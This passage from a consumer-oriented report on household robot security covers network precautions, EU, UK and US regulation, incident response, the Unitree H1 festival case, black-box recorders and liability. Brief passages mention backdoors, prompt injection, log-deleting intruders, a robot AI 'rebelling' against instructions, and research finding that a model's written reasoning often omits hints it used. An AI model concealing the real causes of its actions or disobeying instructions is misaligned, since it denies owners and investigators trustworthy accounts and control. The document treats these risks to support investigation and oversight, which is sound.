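A maker's record of fixing security flaws is better evidence than its advertising. SharkNinja, for example, took 141 days to fix a flaw after tokay0 reported it. A buyer can search for the maker's name and "vulnerability" and note how long each fix took. Finding no reports may only mean that nobody has looked for flaws.

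### What an owner can do

Putting the robot on a separate guest network, which most routers can provide, makes it harder for an intruder who takes over the robot to reach the family's computers. A Wi-Fi password stolen from the robot, as was possible with the Shark vacuums, would also give access only to the guest network. But a guest network would not have stopped anyone from watching through a DJI or Ecovacs vacuum, because the pictures travelled through the maker's cloud. The case for using one is based on how networks work, and there seem to be no measurements of how many attacks on household robots it prevents.

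Automatic updates should stay on unless the maker has reported a dangerous fault in the new version. They can't repair a flaw that the maker doesn't know about or has chosen not to fix.

Many apps let owners mark rooms as off limits. The robot's software enforces these zones, so a mapping error or a hacker can defeat them. A closed door keeps out any robot vacuum, whatever caused it to head for the room. A humanoid robot may be able to open doors, so a nursery would need a lock that the robot cannot operate.

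The owner should also know who holds the main account and who else can log in. A unique password stops intruders who try passwords stolen from other websites, and a login code sent to the owner's phone adds further protection. Google reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message blocked all automated attempts to take over its accounts and 76% of targeted attacks. The results may differ for robot accounts, and a code does not stop a partner who can pick up the owner's phone. Both adults in a household should therefore be able to see the list of users and remove themselves from the other's control. After a separation, the safety planning described earlier should come before changing any password.

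The most useful measures for the family in the worked example are free. The parents can keep the child out of the kitchen while the humanoid cooks, and agree now on what happens to the accounts if one of them moves out.

### What the law requires

Five sets of rules deal with the security or safety of connected products, and none covers every cause of harm.

| Rules | Applies from | Main subject | Largely uncovered |
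|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Security of connected products | Broken parts, wrong decisions, rebellion, misuse by account holders |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Dangerous movement, including after tampering | Spying and misuse of data; probably all vacuums |
| EU radio-equipment security rules | 1 August 2025 | Networks, personal data and payment fraud | Broken parts, wrong decisions, rebellion, misuse by account holders |
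| UK product security law | 29 April 2024 | Passwords, reports of flaws and stated support periods | Everything except some forms of compromise |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary | A security label | Broken parts, wrong decisions, rebellion, misuse by account holders; all unlabelled products |

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to other devices or networks, which include most household robots. From December 2027, makers will have to control access, protect commands against manipulation, and collect only the data that the product needs. They will also have to turn on automatic security updates by default where applicable, and keep them separate from new functions where technically feasible. Makers must support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for a shorter time, and must show buyers the month and year when support ends.

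Robots that reach the market before that date have to meet these requirements only if someone substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. The reporting duties, however, already apply to older models.

If a maker learns that strangers are using a flaw in its vacuums to watch families, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours of finding out. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. The maker sends everything through one online platform, which informs the national security teams and ENISA. Markovic's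 *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed in September that the platform was live. The maker must also tell the affected owners, and if it is too slow, the national team may do so.

Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that this duty applies only when there is reliable evidence of malicious use or a severe incident, so a dangerous flaw alone does not trigger it. The Shark flaw probably would not have qualified, since there is no public evidence that criminals used it. DJI's case is harder to judge, because a severe incident need not be malicious, and Azdoufal received data from thousands of strangers' homes. The rule also depends on what a maker notices. The Act will require products to record access to data and functions, but users may opt out.

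The Act sets stricter assessment procedures for some products, including security cameras, baby monitors and connected toys that talk or film. Having a camera does not by itself put a vacuum in this group, so most vacuum makers will probably be able to assess their own products. The risk assessment must cover users' health and safety, but only in connection with security. A gear that cracks through wear comes under other product safety rules, such as the EU's General Product Safety Regulation.

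The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Regulation, deals much more directly with dangerous movement. Its control-system rules require machines to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". A machine must not change its own safety limits while learning if this could create a hazard, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once someone has given the command. The stopping rule would apply to a robot that ignored a stop command, whether or not its behaviour was considered rebellion.

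The emergency stop must not create additional risks, but it may trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could kneel before its power goes off. Losing the network connection must not cause a hazard or make the machine drop what it is holding. The rules on tampering require machines to protect safety-critical software against corruption and to collect evidence of changes to it, including legitimate ones.

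The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Baker McKenzie notes that machines placed on the market earlier come under the 2006 Machinery Directive. According to Euro Security's *7 Tips for Manufacturers and Operators*, an independent body must test safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. This gives makers another reason to keep the safety controller simple.

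The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules already cover. The European Commission's guide to the older directive classes vacuum cleaners as household appliances but garden machines as machinery, so the new regulation probably covers robot mowers but not robot vacuums. A humanoid that cooks and cleans could be classed as either. If authorities treat it as an appliance, the rules best suited to the most dangerous robot in the home would not apply, and its safety would depend on more general requirements and on standards such as ISO 13482.

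The radio-equipment security rules cover Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices that can communicate over the internet. Makers must prevent harm to networks and protect personal data, and devices that transfer money also need protection against fraud. Makers can show compliance by following the EN 18031 standards, but the Commission does not accept these as sufficient for products that let users choose not to set a password.

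British law bans passwords that are the same on every device or easy to guess. Makers must also say how people can report flaws and publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum length for that period, so a maker can comply by publishing a very short one. The law also would not have required DJI's server to check who owned a robot.

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for consumer devices that meet security criteria. The FCC adopted the scheme in 2024, but UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead it, withdrew in December 2025, so buyers can infer little about a robot from a missing label. The separate import restriction limits which new foreign-made models companies may sell. Paganini (2026) notes in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* that the restriction names no confirmed attack campaign against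 robots in use.

None of these rules specifically requires a robot to show a woman that her husband has logged in with a valid password and is watching her through its camera. A maker could wire a light to the camera's power supply so that the light comes on whenever the camera is running. On a vacuum that navigates by camera, the light would be on during every clean, so the robot would also need a distinct signal for live viewing.

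## After an incident: telling a malfunction from a takeover

When a robot vacuum starts driving around at three in the morning, its owner may need to have it repaired, change a password or call the police. The records that could show the cause are easy to lose within the first hour, so a household should know beforehand what to do and in what order.

### The first hour

1. Get people and pets away from the robot. A walking robot may fall when it stops, so 3 metres is a sensible distance.
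2. Stop it, with the stop button if it has one. Lifting a vacuum off the floor also works.
3. Block the robot in the router's settings. Unplugging the router may erase its list of recent connections, which many home routers keep only in temporary memory. If the robot has its own mobile connection, switch the robot off instead.
4. Save the records. Photograph the room, take screenshots of the app's history and its list of logged-in devices, and note the time, the software version and what people were saying and doing. Ask the maker in writing to keep its server logs.
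5. Report the incident to the maker, to the product safety authority if the robot is dangerous, and to the police if a person may have been behind it. The maker may then have reporting duties of its own.

An owner who suspects a partner should do the safety planning described earlier before step 3.

A factory reset fixes many faulty devices, but it usually deletes the robot's logs, its list of paired phones and any program an intruder has added. If the behaviour then stops, nobody can tell whether the cause was a corrupted file, a bad setting or an intruder's program. The reset may also fail to end a takeover, because an intruder who has the owner's password, or who uses a flaw in the maker's server, can return once the robot is back online.

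Switching off the power also destroys some evidence, because it empties the computer's working memory. *Volatile memory forensics for the Robot Operating System* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that extracts evidence from this memory on robots using ROS, a widely used middleware. The paper demonstrates the tool on an attack in which an outsider disrupts the robot's behaviour by removing one of its programs from the middleware's register. An owner could mistake this for an ordinary software crash. Few households can get a specialist to copy the memory before the battery runs out, so they should switch off a dangerous robot anyway. The logs in permanent storage normally survive.

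### What each sign can mean

| Sign | Most obvious cause | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A command in the log that nobody in the home gave | Compromise | A forgotten schedule, a voice assistant that misheard the television, a delayed message, a wrong clock |
| A login from an unknown place | Compromise | A relative on holiday, a VPN, a mobile network whose addresses appear to be in another city |
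| The same behaviour in many homes at once | A fleet takeover | A faulty update, a server error, a clock change |
| Behaviour that recurs with the same scene or phrase | A wrong decision by the AI | A backdoor, a prompt injection, sunlight that blinds a sensor at that spot |
| Sensor or motor errors just before the event | A broken part | Radio interference, false readings from an intruder, a collision that came first |

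An investigator can narrow down an unexplained command by comparing the records of the phone, the server and the robot:

- If the server received the command but the owner's phone did not send it, someone used another device, or the server started a scheduled task.
- If the robot received the command but the server did not send it, the command came by voice, by Bluetooth or over the home network, or the robot's own AI produced it.
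- If the motors moved and the robot has no record of a command, the electronics may be faulty, or an intruder may have controlled the motors directly or deleted the entry.

A clean log on the robot is weak evidence that nobody broke in, because an intruder with administrator rights can delete entries. A login from a known device doesn't rule out misuse either, since the person misusing the robot could be a husband using his own phone.

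When reports come from many homes, their timing matters more than their number. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 robots and each one starts by itself once in ten years because of a random fault. On an average day, about 27 will start this way. Random faults could therefore easily produce 20 reports in a day, but they are very unlikely to produce 20 in the same minute, since the average for a minute is about 0.02. The maker can then compare software versions. If only the robots with last night's update started, the update is the most likely cause, though somebody may have tampered with the update.

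After saving the records, the owner of a robot vacuum can test whether a suspicious phrase triggers the misbehavior, with the robot offline and nobody near it. If the robot misbehaves in all five trials with the phrase and in none of five without it, the phrase probably matters, because chance alone would put all five failures in the trials with the phrase only once in 252 cases. The result would also show that the misbehavior doesn't require an intruder to be connected at the time, but it wouldn't rule out a backdoor, which also works offline. Testing a humanoid this way is a job for specialists.

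Outside interference can cause errors even when nobody is attacking the robot. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot pulled a student into a hug during a dance at a university sports event in Xi'an in April 2026. *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, attributes this to interference from drone signals. Deliberately jamming the robot's radio link might have produced the same errors.

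A robot can also cause harm without any error. In *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, Prada (2026) reports that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". A robot that kicks correctly can still hit a child who has walked into the path of the kick.

### The Unitree H1 at a festival

In February 2025 a video from a Chinese festival showed a Unitree H1 humanoid lurching towards people behind a barrier. Security staff pulled it back. NDTV's *AI Robot Attacks Crowd At China Festival* (2025) quotes a viewer who wrote that an AI-controlled robot had "attacked a human".

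Even the place and date are uncertain. NDTV puts the event in Tianjin on 9 February, while OODA Loop's *Tianjin Robot Incident Raises Alarm Over Public Safety and Robotics* gives 6 February. Black Dot Research, in *Does this video show an AI humanoid robot attacking and headbutting a woman?* (2025), traced it to a lantern festival in Taishan on 15 February, partly by the guards' uniforms. It also found clearer footage from other angles, in which the robot touches nobody. The barrier had a shelf near the ground that is hidden in the viral clip, and the robot could have tripped on it. Black Dot Research rated the claim of an attack "unproven".

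The organisers blamed a "robotic failure" and said the robot had passed safety tests, according to NDTV, which cites the newspaper Metro. The Asia Business Daily's *When Reaching Out to the Robot, It Suddenly Snaps Its Head Forward* reports that the manufacturer called it an accident caused by "program settings or sensor errors". These are two different faults, and the robot could have tripped on the barrier without either. The Express Tribune left open whether the robot had tried to hit people or had stumbled.

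The footage is consistent with a stumble, a software fault or a wrong command from an operator. A walking robot that starts to tip may take a quick step forward to regain its balance, and from the front this looks like a charge. Readings from the legs and the balance sensor could separate these explanations, but nobody appears to have published them. If the robot tripped, they would show a blow to the leg before the body tipped.

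There is no evidence of a hack. The UniPwn Bluetooth flaw also affected the H1, so an attack might have been possible that February. An investigator would need evidence such as an unknown device in the robot's connection log to infer that one took place.

There is even less evidence of intent. H1 robots had reportedly trained with AI for three months for a televised dance that winter, but that training doesn't give a robot a reason to attack. A few seconds of video can't show what aim the robot's AI had, if any, or whether it knowingly disobeyed an instruction.

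A threat model can record the case as a sudden movement by a humanoid near people at a public event, with the cause unknown. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025), an AI-generated summary, presents both the attack and the malfunction as facts, so the threat model should not copy its wording. The H1 is 180 cm tall and weighs 47 kg, so it could have hurt somebody whatever the cause.

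When another H1 flailed its arms while hanging from a test frame, some viewers again saw aggression, but heise's *Malfunction* considers a coding error more likely.

### What a recorder has to keep

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators do not have to rely on witnesses and video. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for a similar device. Their ethical black box receives data from the robot's sensors, motors and decision software but sends nothing back, so it cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When it is full, it overwrites the oldest entries, so an owner who keeps using a robot after an incident may erase the record of it.

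| Record | What an investigator can learn | In the 2022 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Each command and its sender | Who asked for the movement | Text of the command optional, no field for the sender |
| Version of the robot and its AI model | Whether an update changed the behaviour | Robot version optional, no field for the AI model |
| Sensor readings and camera pictures | What the robot could detect | Optional |
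| Ordered and actual joint positions | Whether the motors did what the software ordered | Optional |
| The AI's decision and its reason | What the AI selected, and on what stated grounds | Optional |

A maker could put the missing items into a free field, but a recorder could also meet the draft's requirements while leaving out almost everything in the table. Comparing ordered and actual positions can also miss a sensor fault. If a faulty elbow sensor reports the wrong angle, the recorder stores that angle as the actual position, and the investigator needs a camera picture or another sensor to find the error.

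The suggested sampling rate is also too low to catch most falls. The draft's default is to record motor and short-range sensor data every 2 seconds, so only about one in six of the 0.35-second falls calculated earlier would include a sample.

Camera pictures take up little space. Saving one every 10 seconds, at about 300 kilobytes each as in the draft's example, uses under 3 gigabytes a day. Privacy is the bigger objection, because an intruder or a relative could look through the pictures. A maker could keep only the last few minutes and save them permanently after a collision, much as cars do.

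The draft protects each entry with a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents. The checksum reveals accidental damage, but someone who alters an entry can calculate a new one to match. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for logs that reveal tampering. One method is to include a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry in the next and regularly store the latest fingerprint outside the robot. If someone later alters an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match.

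In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues tested a recorder in a staged accident. Volunteers acted out a warehouse quarrel in which a man wearing a powered exoskeleton might have pushed a colleague. Later he lay injured under a fallen box. The investigators, who did not know the script, interviewed the cast and examined the log.

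The investigators were confident that the power had failed because all the recorded values had dropped to zero at the time of the second accident. They were much less sure about the push. The log showed no arm movement, but because of a real fault that day it contained no data from the muscle sensors. The log also could not show whether the power loss was deliberate. The organisers had disconnected the power on purpose, but a broken cable would have produced the same zeros.

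*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) recommends why-because analysis for working out causes from a sequence of events. For each factor, the investigator asks whether the accident would still have happened without it. In the paper's fictional example, an old woman falls from a chair and her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. The robot didn't cause the fall, but repeated disinfection has damaged its sensors and it has lost its connection to the home's sensors. The same test can show that a hacker and a missing speed limit both caused an injury.

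Their framework calls for an independent lead investigator, supported by one of the maker's engineers, because the maker controls the logs. In 2020 they knew of no public body responsible for investigating accidents involving such robots. Households still mostly depend on the maker's goodwill.

### Why the AI's explanation is weak evidence

If an owner asks a talking robot why it hit someone, its language model will usually produce a fluent answer. The model generates that answer after the event from the available text and patterns in human explanations, without reliable access to the calculations that led to the movement. It may also answer "Why did you attack her?" differently from "What went wrong?"

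Reasons the AI wrote before the movement are better evidence than reasons it gives afterward, but they can still be incomplete. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave AI models test questions that included hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a robot's written reasoning could also leave out the real cause of a movement. An intruder who has changed the AI's instructions can influence its explanation too.

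*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) points out that common tools for explaining AI decisions, such as LIME and SHAP, explain individual predictions but cannot reconstruct the sequence of decisions that led to an incident. It proposes a robot that records, as it works, which sensor evidence led to each action and why it rejected the alternatives.

An investigator can check the AI's stated reason against other evidence. If the AI wrote that the floor was clear, the camera picture may show whether a child was in view. An empty floor would suggest that the AI made a mistake. If the child is visible, the AI may have failed to recognise her or may have ignored her, and only ignoring her could be rebellion.

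### Who has to act, and who may have to pay

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A robot is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

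| Cause | Who has to act | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Broken part or software fault | The maker, with a repair or recall | The maker of the robot, and of the faulty part |
| Wrong decision or rebellion | The maker, with tighter limits or a changed AI model | The maker, if the behaviour made the robot defective |
| Compromise | The maker closes the flaw, the owner secures the account, the police look for the intruder | The intruder, and the maker if weak security contributed |
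| Authorised misuse | Whoever can withdraw the access, and the police if it is a crime | The person who misused it, possibly their employer; the maker only if a defect contributed |

According to the directive's preamble, a maker who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes, so a victim does not have to prove whether the AI made a wrong decision or rebelled.

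A takeover does not automatically free the maker from liability either. If an intruder exploited a missing ownership check to swing a humanoid's arm into a guest, the maker could owe her full compensation and would have to try to recover the money from the intruder. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, as when an injured owner had ignored a security update, but this would not normally apply to the guest.

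The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a breach of privacy alone, so a family watched by a stranger would usually have to rely on data-protection law.

Outside these rules, whoever ran the event may have to pay. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) summarises reports that a Unitree robot performing martial arts at a museum kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth, and her family reached a settlement with the museum's operator. Such a settlement can pay for treatment without establishing why the robot did not stop.

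Missing records can also count against a maker under the directive. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose its evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The outcome is less clear if the maker never kept a log, though courts can ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove. An owner who plans to make a claim should have an independent expert copy the robot's records before the robot goes back for inspection.
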